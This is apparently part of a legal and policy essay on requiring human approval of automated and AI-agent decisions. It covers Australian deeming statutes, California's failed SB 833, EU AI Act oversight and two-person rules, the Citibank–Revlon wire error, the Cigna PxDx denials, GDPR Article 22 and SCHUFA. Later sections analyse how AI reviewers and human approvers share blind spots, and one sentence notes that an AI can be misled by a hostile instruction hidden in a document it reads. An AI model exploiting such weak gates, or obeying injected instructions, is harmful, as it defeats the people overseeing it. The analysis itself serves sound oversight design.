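In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia came closest to addressing whether an official decision requires human thought. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. The officer handling the request, Mr Celantano, spoke to both men and agreed that Pintarich could have until the end of January 2015 to pay the tax itself. He then keyed some details into a computer template and did not read the resulting letter before it went out.

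In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" an estimated interest charge. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on the last day allowed. In May 2016 the office refused to waive more than a small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to waive the charge and could not use it again.

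All three judges thought the natural reading of the letter favoured Pintarich, but two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled against him. In their view, deciding to waive the interest required both reaching a conclusion through a mental process and expressing it in an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had not reached any conclusion about the interest. He had wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much. The majority conceded that the result might seem unfair but expected such cases to be rare, because officials' letters usually match their intentions.

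Justice Kerr disagreed and would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practice and whether people outside the agency would see it as a decision. A letter about tax from an authorised tax officer would pass this test, but a tax demand from a dog catcher would not. He compared the case to that of an officer who dictates a letter and signs a faulty version without reading it. That officer could not later disown the letter. Kerr said the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" because automated systems were already making decisions in bulk.

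Kerr has the stronger argument about who should carry the risk. Pintarich had the letter and could not know what Celantano was thinking, while the tax office designed the template and could have made someone read the result. Unlike in *Giordano*, where a defendant was protected from the government because the right person had not exercised judgment, the government was protected here because nobody had, even though Pintarich had done what its letter asked. If that became the general rule for automated letters, an agency could hold citizens to the letters it liked and disown the others.

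However, the case decided less than its reputation suggests. Nobody argued that the computer had made a decision, and the majority accepted that its two-part formula might not suit every legal issue. Even so, the case gave Australian agencies a good reason to seek clear legislation from Parliament before letting software make decisions.

### Statutes that treat the computer's decision as the officer's

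Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act, added in 2001, lets the Minister arrange for computer programs under the Minister's control to make decisions that migration law allows or requires the Minister to make. The law then treats the Minister as having made those decisions. Lawyers call this a deeming provision because it declares something to be so for legal purposes, whether or not it happened. Section 495B lets the Minister replace certain computer decisions with ones more favourable to the applicant.

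Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal legislation, now treats provisions of this kind as necessary. Under its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), a system needs express authority to make an administrative decision under legislation, and the legislation must nominate a human being, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. The nominee may instead be an agency with its own legal personality. Departments must take advice from the Attorney-General's Department before asking for a power to automate discretion or evaluative judgment, such as deciding whether someone is a "fit and proper person".

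The strongest arguments for deeming concern its benefits to citizens. If a clause like section 495A had covered Pintarich's letter as the product of an authorised system, the tax office could hardly have argued that no human had made the decision in it. A person who is refused a visa also needs a decision to challenge and someone to name as the respondent, and deeming supplies both. It also addresses one of the Fourth Circuit's worries, because a minister whom the law treats as the decision-maker cannot easily blame a subordinate for acting without permission. For simple entitlements, applicants may benefit more from a quick and consistent answer than from an official's attention.

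The objection is that such a provision keeps the officer's name but removes the officer's judgment. If Congress added a clause to the wiretap law under which the Attorney General is taken to have authorised any application that a department computer approves, voters and courts could still identify a responsible official. But the Attorney General's limited time would no longer hold down the number of wiretaps, and no senior person would have looked at any of them. Approvals like the ones Lindenbaum initialled would become lawful, and the computer could issue them in bulk. Courts could not hold these wiretaps invalid for lack of the Attorney General's approval, because the law would treat that approval as given.

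Deeming a computer's decision to be the named official's gives up very little if the legislature only wanted a correct calculation and someone to answer for errors. But if it wanted the official to hesitate before acting, or a senior person to consider unusual cases, deeming effectively removes the gate, even though the statute still names the official. A drafter who wants to keep the official's judgment can follow the Civil Rights Act of 1968, which requires the Attorney General or the Deputy Attorney General to certify certain prosecutions and adds that the function "may not be delegated". To cover AI agents, it would be wise to also state that a computer program may not perform the function.

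### Australia's unfinished reform

A 2026 Australian bill would extend deeming to much more contested decisions. It concerns the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people. In June, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) pointed out that the bill expressly allowed automation of decisions that involve discretion and evaluative judgment. On the university's reading, a computer could decide a person's support needs and access to funding. *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented expansion of automated government decision-making*, a news digest from Feedbagel, quotes another item in the bill's list, "a state of mind being formed". That wording would address the *Pintarich* majority's objection directly, because the law would treat software as supplying the mental process that the judges had found missing.

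The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes a more modest purpose, giving examples of administrative tasks such as processing claims and payments. After criticism, the government added a duty on the scheme's chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. People can learn from these details how a system will work, but the duty does not require a human to review any decision. The department's list of later Senate amendments, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), does not mention automation. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026 and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to the NDIS (2026) website.

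Australia still has no general law setting common limits for all such provisions. In July 2023 a royal commission found that Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments, had been unlawful, and it recommended a legal framework for automated decisions. The government consulted on such a framework in 2024 and early 2025, and in July 2026 it put the Attorney-General in charge of the work (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). In September a spokesperson for the Attorney-General said consultations were continuing, according to a news report reproduced as Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

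Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a parliamentary tracking site, it would generally prevent the automation of discretionary judgments, with exceptions, and would create no new power to automate. In late November the bill was still before parliament, with no recorded progress since its introduction, and the government was unlikely to support it.

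The main example in Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) is an algorithm whose decisions on aged care funding were final for most of a year, with no human able to override a wrong result. After complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, the government allowed staff to correct results that were "clearly incorrect". In November a Senate committee went further and asked for an immediate change in the law to let health professionals override the algorithm, according to Head Topics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight*.

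## Approval before an action, by one person or two

The judges in *Pintarich* had to infer whether a tax decision required human thought. A legislature can settle that question in advance by passing a statute that requires human approval before an action. California's Senate Bill 833 would have required such approval for AI in state-run infrastructure. The bill failed, but its drafters rewrote the approval clause more than once, and their changes show how easily such a requirement can be weakened.

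### SB 833 clause by clause

The last version of the bill on CalMatters' Digital Democracy site is dated 17 July 2025. It would have applied to any state agency responsible for operating, managing, overseeing or controlling access to critical infrastructure, including dams, energy, transport, and water and wastewater systems. The imaginary water agency is a state body, so the bill would have covered it. The bill would not have covered city water departments, although cities and local districts supply water to most Californian homes. It might also have excluded the operator of the state's power grid, whose plan to manage outages with AI was cited by an Assembly committee, because the operator is a nonprofit corporation and not a state department.

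The trigger covered every AI system, and every simpler "automated decision system", that an agency used to run the infrastructure or control access to it. Unlike the invented rule, it did not single out long cut-offs or any other dangerous kind of action.

Each agency had to name at least one employee as "oversight personnel", who would set up a mechanism ensuring that a human did two jobs, one of which was to monitor the system's operations in real time. The bill did not specify what the monitor should look for, or how many systems one person could watch at once. Read strictly, it required someone at a screen whenever the agent was running. A week has 168 hours, so monitoring an agent that runs continuously would take more than four full-time employees, before allowing for holidays.

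A human also had to review and approve "any plan or action" that the system proposed before it was carried out. If approving a plan is enough, the water agency's duty engineer can sign the night's pumping schedule at 6 p.m. and have little more to approve. If the engineer must also approve each action under the plan, he or she may get hundreds of requests before morning. The first reading is more practical, but the engineer's approval doesn't cover what the agent does if a main bursts at 2 a.m. and it departs from the schedule. The bill would have worked better if it had treated each departure as a new plan.

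The oversight employee also had to take annual training from the state's Department of Technology and assess the system every year. The assessment covered the system's performance and risks and the agency's compliance, and a summary went to the department.

The bill set no fine or other penalty for an agency that let its AI agent act without approval, though a resident might have been able to ask a court to order the agency to comply.

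### An exception that operators apply to themselves

The approval clause had an exception. If the oversight personnel determined that prior approval was "substantially disruptive to the operation of the covered AI system", the agency had to replace it with periodic reviews of what the system had done. The monitoring duty would still have applied.

An earlier version of the exception covered only existing automated systems that were critical to state infrastructure, and only if human oversight would cause an immediate pause that destabilised them. The July text extended the exception to new systems, lowered the test from destabilisation to substantial disruption, and gave the decision to the agency's own staff. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) defends the change in its bill analysis as flexibility to suit each agency's circumstances.

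The approval requirement needed some flexibility. California's transport department has pilot corridors where AI adjusts signals to live traffic. If an employee had to approve every signal adjustment, traffic conditions would change before the system could respond.

But the test concerned disruption to the AI system, not to the water supply or the traffic. Waiting for a human disrupts almost any system that would otherwise act alone, so the exception would have been easiest to claim for the most autonomous agents. The exception also seems to have applied to a whole system. Suppose the water agent adjusts pumps many times a day and makes one or two long cut-offs a year. If the oversight employee truthfully reported that approving every pump adjustment was unworkable, the agency would no longer need approval for the cut-offs either. An exception for specified kinds of action would have avoided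 this.

The employee who made this determination worked for the agency and also assessed its compliance. The bill did not require the employee to give reasons, notify anyone or seek a second opinion, and it did not define "periodically". An agency short of money would have had a motive to determine that approval was disruptive.

California's Department of Technology surveyed 204 state bodies about high-risk automated decision systems, and all 198 that replied reported having none. The Assembly committee found this hard to reconcile with the wide and growing use of AI it had described. The survey used a different definition from the bill's, but the replies show how leniently agencies may classify their own systems when nobody checks.

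### How the bill died

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 833 in February 2025 as only a statement of intent. The Senate passed a fuller text 37 to 0 on 3 June. In *Senate Approves McNerney’s Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*, his office promised "commonsense safeguards" and the first law of its kind in the nation.

In the Assembly, McNerney added a duty to report accidents involving AI, which would have applied to companies as well as state agencies. The fine for a late report was up to $500 for every seven days of delay. Business groups led by TechNet objected to the tight deadlines and the risk of exposing confidential information. In July, McNerney removed the reporting duty, along with the fine, which was the bill's only penalty. The Assembly's privacy committee then approved the bill 15 to 0.

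The remaining obstacle was money. The Department of Technology expected to spend $1.8 million in the first year and $1.5 million a year after that. The Office of Emergency Services wanted six full-time staff, at a cost of $4.6 million in the first year and $2.6 million a year after that. Legislative analysts thought the total for all affected agencies could reach tens of millions of dollars a year.

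In August 2025 SB 833 went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's suspense file, where members weigh the cost of many bills together in a process that LAist calls secretive. The committee put off its decision for a year. Its *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) then lists the bill as "Hold in committee", without a reason. The bill's start date, 1 July 2026, had already passed. The committee also held SB 1106, a bill on agentic AI, but passed McNerney's SB 947, on automated decisions about workers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

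As of late November, SB 833's legislative history showed no later action. The 2025–2026 session has ended, according to National Law Review's *California’s AI-in-the-Workplace Legislative Blitz* (2026), so reviving the idea will require a new bill.

### The workload of approving everything

The cost estimates assumed that agencies would find some workable form of approval. Suppose the water agent proposes 2,000 actions a day and a careful reviewer needs three minutes for each. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours a day, so the agency would need 12 or 13 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks to supervise one agent. A single engineer reviewing the whole list in one shift would have about 14 seconds per action.

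If the gate covers only 2% of the actions, 40 need approval, and reviewing them takes two hours. One engineer can do that properly alongside other work. This is the main argument for a narrow trigger. For the same reason, SB 833's main rule was probably unworkable for any busy agent unless approving a plan was enough to satisfy it.

But a narrow trigger has to select the right 40 actions. Suppose ten of the 2,000 would cause serious harm. If the trigger catches nine of them and the reviewer recognises 90% of those, the agency stops about eight. A better reviewer could not stop the tenth, because it never reaches review. To stop more harmful actions, the agency may do better to examine a random sample of the actions that skip review, and to widen the trigger when it finds a dangerous kind that the drafters had not foreseen.

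An average of 40 requests a day is manageable if they are spread out, but faults in a water network tend to occur together. If a storm produces all 40 within a few minutes, a lone engineer will need two hours to clear the queue, and the last decision may concern a burst main. The invented rule avoids that delay by letting the agency isolate a burst main without approval. An agency can also keep more reviewers on call, or have the engineer approve certain emergency steps in advance.

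### Oversight without approval in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act instead requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what overseers must be able to do, as appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand the system's limits, notice abnormal behavior, interpret the output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system in a safe state.

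None of this requires the system to wait for permission. Suppose the agent cuts off District 7 within seconds while a trained engineer watches with a stop button within reach. If the engineer could intervene effectively, the system might well comply with Article 14. Under SB 833's main rule, the same cut-off would be unlawful unless the engineer had agreed to it first.

Prior approval can still become compulsory through the instructions for use. Article 14 lets a provider specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the system's instructions. If those instructions require a human to approve every long cut-off, a water agency that switches off the approval step breaks the law. But the provider decides whether to include that requirement, and one that markets its system as autonomous may prefer to leave it out.

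The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the operator to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The operator must monitor the system, report serious incidents, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. The authority requirement matters particularly at night. A duty engineer who can see that the agent is making a mistake, but has to wake a manager before overruling it, probably lacks the authority that the article requires.

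Article 26 also requires police to seek authorisation when they use a high-risk system to search recorded images for a particular suspect or convicted person. The authorisation must come from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review in court. Police can request it beforehand, or without undue delay and within 48 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. They don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a possible suspect from objective facts. Late authorisation is tolerable here because deletion can undo at least part of the harm. It would be little use for a water cut-off, which might be over before anyone requested approval.

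### When an agent is high-risk, and from when

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two kinds. The first is AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside conformity assessment. The second is AI intended for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or border control. Classification therefore depends more on the purposes for which a provider offers an agent than on the agent's general abilities.

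Operators cannot avoid the high-risk classification by adding a human approver. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a reason to classify them differently. Splitting the work among several agents does not avoid the classification either, because the draft, as quoted by Enzai, covers agentic systems whose "linked actions" together serve a high-risk purpose.

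Classification is less certain for the water agency. Annex III covers AI in water supply only when it is a safety component, and the 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus narrowed that term. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant only to optimise performance, efficiency, automation or convenience do not qualify. An agent that isolates burst mains to prevent flooding would probably have a safety function. An agent sold only to cut the electricity bill for pumping might not, although its mistakes could leave the same clinic without water.

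The draft guidelines could still cover the second agent. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* reports that the Commission also counts a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health, safety or property, whatever its purpose. That is the better test for a gate, because losing water harms residents even if the agent was only meant to save money. The Commission published the draft in May, before legislators adopted the Omnibus, and planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

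The Omnibus also delayed Articles 14 and 26, which will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The regulation's stated reason is delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

Some systems have longer to comply. A provider that lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the Act's cut-off date can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, the final deadline is 2 August 2030, which FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also shows. A public water agency that buys an existing product today might therefore use it for more than three years before Article 14 applies. Vendors of AI agents often replace the underlying language model,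 and people will probably disagree about whether a new model is a significant change of design.

### Whether Article 14 suits agents

The Act's definitions cover AI agents, as an *EU AI Act FAQ* also concludes, but its oversight rules may still not work for them.

The first objection to Article 14 is that much of it is written for a system that produces an output, such as a score or recommendation, and a person who decides what to do with it. A doctor can disregard a mistaken diagnosis on a screen, but an agent's output may be a closed valve, a sent payment or a deleted file, and the action may already have happened by the time the overseer sees it. Overriding it then means taking a second action to repair the first, which is not always possible. A stop button has a related weakness, because it prevents only the steps that come after someone presses it.

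The article's wording is flexible, however. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and it must aim to prevent or minimise risks. If an agent can do irreversible harm faster than any person can react, a regulator could reasonably conclude that overseeing it "effectively" requires a pause for approval before the dangerous step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reads the article similarly and calls for an enforcement point that can stop a tool call.

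This second reading is the more convincing account of the law's purpose, but it gives operators little certainty because Article 14 does not identify the actions that need a pause. Providers will have to decide which ones do, and may learn only after an accident that a regulator disagrees.

Much will depend on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist would record that the water agency has a stop button and a trained engineer. An experiment could stage a mistaken cut-off during a simulated night shift and time the engineer's response. If the valves always closed before the engineer could react, the agency would have good evidence that cut-offs needed prior approval.

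### Two people instead of one

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The rule exists because an incorrect match can have serious consequences for the person identified, according to a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. Mishcon de Reya quotes another part of the recital, which allows the two people to belong to the same organisation or different ones, and one of them to be the person operating the system. Two colleagues could therefore satisfy the rule if each actually checked the match.

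The two-person rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Agencies in these areas are some of the most likely users of such systems, and people they misidentify may be detained or turned away at a border. The exception is still better designed than SB 833's, because legislators, not the police force itself, must decide that a second check is too burdensome.

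Two-person sign-off is much older than AI. US military rules for the custody of nuclear weapons require at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. Each must understand the task well enough to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step. A guard who knows nothing about the procedure cannot be the second person, however trustworthy, because the guard would not notice sabotage.

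Banks apply a similar rule, called dual control or maker and checker, to payments. One employee enters a transfer and another releases it, and the software blocks the same account from doing both. This makes theft harder because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. It should also catch honest mistakes, but only if the checker reviews the payment with some care and can recognize a mistake.

Citibank had a stricter version in August 2020, with three people on each large payment. The bank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but it also sent them nearly $900 million of its own money. All three people approved the payment because they misunderstood the payment software, according to *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021), a decision of the federal court in New York. They had to fill in three fields to keep the loan principal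 inside the bank, and each of them believed that one was enough. Citibank spent two years in litigation over the money that some lenders refused to return.

The three approvals at Citibank all failed because the approvers had the same mistaken belief about the software. Nobody at the bank was dishonest, and by the court's account nobody simply skipped the check. A water agency would run the same risk if both of its engineers had learned the network from the same outdated map.

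### What the second reviewer adds

The benefit of a second reviewer is easy to calculate if the two make their mistakes independently. Suppose each misses 10% of bad actions. Out of 1,000 bad actions, the first reviewer would let through 100, and the second would let through ten of those.

Now suppose the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's decision half the time. The first still misses 10% of bad actions. The second copies half of those mistakes, which lets through 5% of all bad actions. The second properly checks the other half but misses a tenth of them, which lets through another 0.5%. The total is 5.5%, or 55 out of 1,000 bad actions, so the agency gets only half the benefit it expected from paying a second reviewer.

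If each reviewer misses a share *m* of bad actions and the second copies the first a share *c* of the time, the pair misses *m* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*). For example, if each reviewer misses 10% of bad actions and the second copies the first one time in ten, the pair misses 1.9%, almost twice the 1% it would miss if the reviewers were fully independent.

Two reviewers can also miss the same bad action without copying each other, because some bad actions are harder to recognise than others. Suppose nine-tenths of the bad actions are fairly obvious and each reviewer misses 5% of them, while the remaining tenth are subtle and each reviewer misses 55%. Each reviewer still misses 10% overall, but even if the two never speak to each other, about 3.3% of all bad actions will get past both of them, mostly subtle ones. The Revlon payment would belong in the subtle group, at least for people who misunderstood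 how the software worked.

A reviewer who knows that a colleague will check the same request may also feel less responsible and be tempted to look less closely. If each reviewer became careless enough to miss 30%, the pair would miss 9%, barely better than one careful person working alone. These figures are hypothetical.

The number of signatures is therefore a poor standard for a legal gate by itself. The word "separately" in Article 14(5) matters, and an enforcement point can partly enforce it. The gateway could hide the first engineer's decision until the second has recorded one, and could show the two engineers requests in a different order. It could also require one engineer to check the clinic's water supply by telephone while the other checks the network map, so that they rely on different information. The agency could occasionally insert a deliberately wrong request to test whether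 both engineers are still checking requests.

Two-person sign-off also causes more delay and doubles the review time for the 40 gated actions a day, from two hours to four. If either reviewer can block an action, and each independently rejects 5% of good proposals, the pair rejects nearly 10% of them. The extra delay and refusals are easy to justify for cutting off a district, but not for changing the speed of a pump.

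### A second AI as the second signatory

An operator that cannot afford a second engineer cannot use a second AI system instead, because Article 14(5) requires two "natural persons", the legal term for human beings. SB 833 would have required only one human approver, so an agency could have added an AI reviewer but not replaced the human with one.

A statute that required approval by "two persons" would be more open to argument, because a company is usually a person in law, although an AI system is not. The federal Dictionary Act, which defines common words in Acts of Congress, makes "person" include corporations unless the context indicates otherwise. A vendor could therefore argue that it was the second person and had approved the action through its software, much as a company can place an order through an automated purchasing system. A court might well reject this argument as defeating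 the purpose of the rule. Drafters can avoid the dispute by using the phrase "natural persons", as Article 14(5) does.

Software can also replace one of the people in a two-person rule without anyone deciding to change the rule. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent enter payments while an employee continues to release them. The payment system still has a maker and a checker with separate accounts, but only one person now looks at each payment, so two-person sign-off has become prior approval by one person. A rule that requires "two users" or "two accounts" would allow this.

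A second AI can be useful whether or not its approval can count. It can examine all 2,000 of the water agent's actions, which no engineer has time to do, and its checks will be as thorough at 4 a.m. as at noon. It may detect that 15 separate pressure changes will together leave a district without water. It could be better than a fixed trigger at finding the actions that need a human's attention.

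As the calculations show, a second AI system is a weak signatory if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If both use the same language model, they are likely to share many blind spots. Using a model from another company should help, but both systems may still rely on the same faulty sensor or outdated map, or be misled by a hostile instruction hidden in a document they both read. The operator therefore has to test how often the two make the same mistake, even when they come from different vendors.

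The AI reviewer can also influence the human one. Suppose the AI misses 10% of bad actions, and the engineer, working alone, also misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1%. But if the engineer accepts the AI's approval without checking half the time, they miss 5.5%. The agency can reduce this risk by letting the AI block or flag an action but not approve one, and by withholding the AI's opinion until the engineer has recorded a decision. If the two disagree, the valve stays open while the engineer looks again.

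## Human review of decisions about individuals

The gates on the water agency's valves protect a whole district, but others protect an individual from a decision such as a refused loan, a rejected insurance claim or a dismissal. These gates usually require a human to review the decision. The agency might face a rule like this if its software started choosing which households to disconnect for unpaid bills.

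Legislators have tried three approaches to human review. California requires a qualified professional to make any decision to deny medical care as unnecessary. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions made without human involvement. Colorado lets companies use software to refuse people but gives anyone refused the right to ask a human to reconsider. All three laws have to distinguish real human decisions from mere sign-off, and an operator with thousands of cases a day has a strong reason to have staff approve the software's decisions without examining them.

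### A doctor has to decide

Health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary. California law had long provided that "no individual" except a competent licensed professional could refuse a request on this ground. An insurer could have argued that this rule did not cover refusals by software, because software is not an individual. SB 1120 removed that argument by explicitly referring to software. It took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*.

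*California SB 1120* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, prohibits an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues, may make that determination. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's individual circumstances and, where applicable, medical history. These tasks are harder to fake than "human review" in general, because an inspector can ask which records the reviewer opened.

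The ban on delays matters because an AI agent that kept asking a clinic for more documents could block a treatment without ever refusing it. The law also sets deadlines for requests made before or during treatment, generally five business days, or 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to health. Since the ban on software covers only denials, delays and modifications, insurers can apparently still automate approvals. Because of the deadlines, an insurer that is short of doctors can't let refusals pile up, and its cheapest lawful response may be to approve more claims.

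When an insurer refuses care, it must give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The doctor can then easily check whether anyone made a decision, because a reviewer who signed thousands of refusals in the past week will struggle to explain one of them.

SB 1120 still allows software to help with the review (Tobey, Birrane and Kopans, 2024, *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*). An AI agent could select the relevant records and draft the refusal, and the doctor could start from that draft. The law sets no minimum time for the review and does not require the doctor to form a view before reading the software's. It also does little for people in health plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law largely shields those plans from state insurance rules.

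Other regulators have similar rules for medicine. Colorado requires a human in the loop for health insurers' coverage decisions, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). PYMNTS reports that California's AB 1979, which applies to treatment itself, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment.

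### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

A duty to involve a doctor can result in almost no actual review. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system used by Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. PxDx checked whether each claim for a test or procedure matched a diagnosis for which Cigna would pay. If it did not, the system put the claim in a batch for a Cigna doctor to deny. Over two months in 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that submitting 50 denials took about ten seconds and that doctors did not open the patients' files.

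At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At three minutes each, they would take 15,000 hours, or two months' work for more than 40 full-time doctors.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as a simple sorting tool, with no AI in it, that sped up payment for routine, low-cost tests. The company said that most claims in the system were paid automatically, and that nobody was denied care, because the review happened after treatment. Refusing a claim after treatment does less harm than refusing surgery in advance, but these patients could still receive a bill. The share of claims paid also doesn't show how carefully Cigna reviewed the ones it refused. And if no doctor considered a claim, it makes little difference to the patient whether the software that rejected it was AI. SB 1120 likewise covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", not only AI.

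Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. The health plan's terms said that a medical director would determine whether care was necessary, and Drozd found it plausible that Cigna had abused its discretion by reading those terms to allow denials through PxDx. At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' account of the facts is true, so the ruling did not establish how long the doctors spent or whether any denial was medically wrong. But it shows the value of naming the decision-maker in a document that patients can enforce, because the plaintiffs could rely on the words "medical director" without having to prove that a doctor would have approved every claim.

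### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An operator can still fully automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for sensitive information such as health data.

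Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an operator cannot avoid Article 22 just by having someone click "confirm". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must be more than a token gesture. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in a case against Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

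Two companies can also split a decision so that neither appears to have automated it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving such a score. When the applicant asked SCHUFA for details of the calculation, it gave only a general explanation, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

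The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could ask only the bank for an explanation, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. They added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

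This reasoning is useful for delegation chains. Suppose a vendor's AI agent scores insurance claims for fraud and an insurer's staff nearly always follow the score. Under *SCHUFA*, the vendor may be the one making the decisions, and if so, it can't avoid the duty by pointing to the insurer's employees. But the court did not say how strongly a customer has to rely on a score. If the insurer follows it in 95% of cases, the vendor is probably making the decisions, but at 60% it could reasonably argue that it isn't.

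Britain has since put the test into legislation through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in British law with new provisions that took effect in February 2026. A decision is now based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

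The Act also made failing the test less serious. Unless a decision uses sensitive data, a British operator can generally automate it, as long as it informs the person and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This weakens the protection, but it also gives operators less reason to have an employee sign a decision that software made, because they can lawfully admit that it was automated.

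The Act does not define "meaningful", but California's privacy regulations define human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists the three requirements. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision. A business that meets this test falls outside California's rules on automated decisions, which apply from 1 January 2027. The test is sensible, but companies gain by claiming that their reviewers meet all three requirements, and outsiders will find it hard to check whether the reviewers do the required analysis.

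### Reconsideration on request in Colorado

Colorado's SB 26-189 does not exempt a company simply because a human reviews every output, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) explains. The law applies when software "materially influences" a decision on matters such as jobs, housing, loans or education. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives the example of a tool that ranks several hundred job applicants. If the manager mainly interviews those at the top, the ranking may have materially influenced the outcome even though the manager did the hiring.

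The company has to tell people that it uses such a system. If the outcome is adverse, it has 30 days to describe the software's role and explain the person's rights, which include correcting wrong data and requesting "meaningful human review". As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defined this as review by someone with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer had to have training, consider the available primary evidence and understand the system's limits. To counter automation bias, the reviewer also could not "default to the system output".

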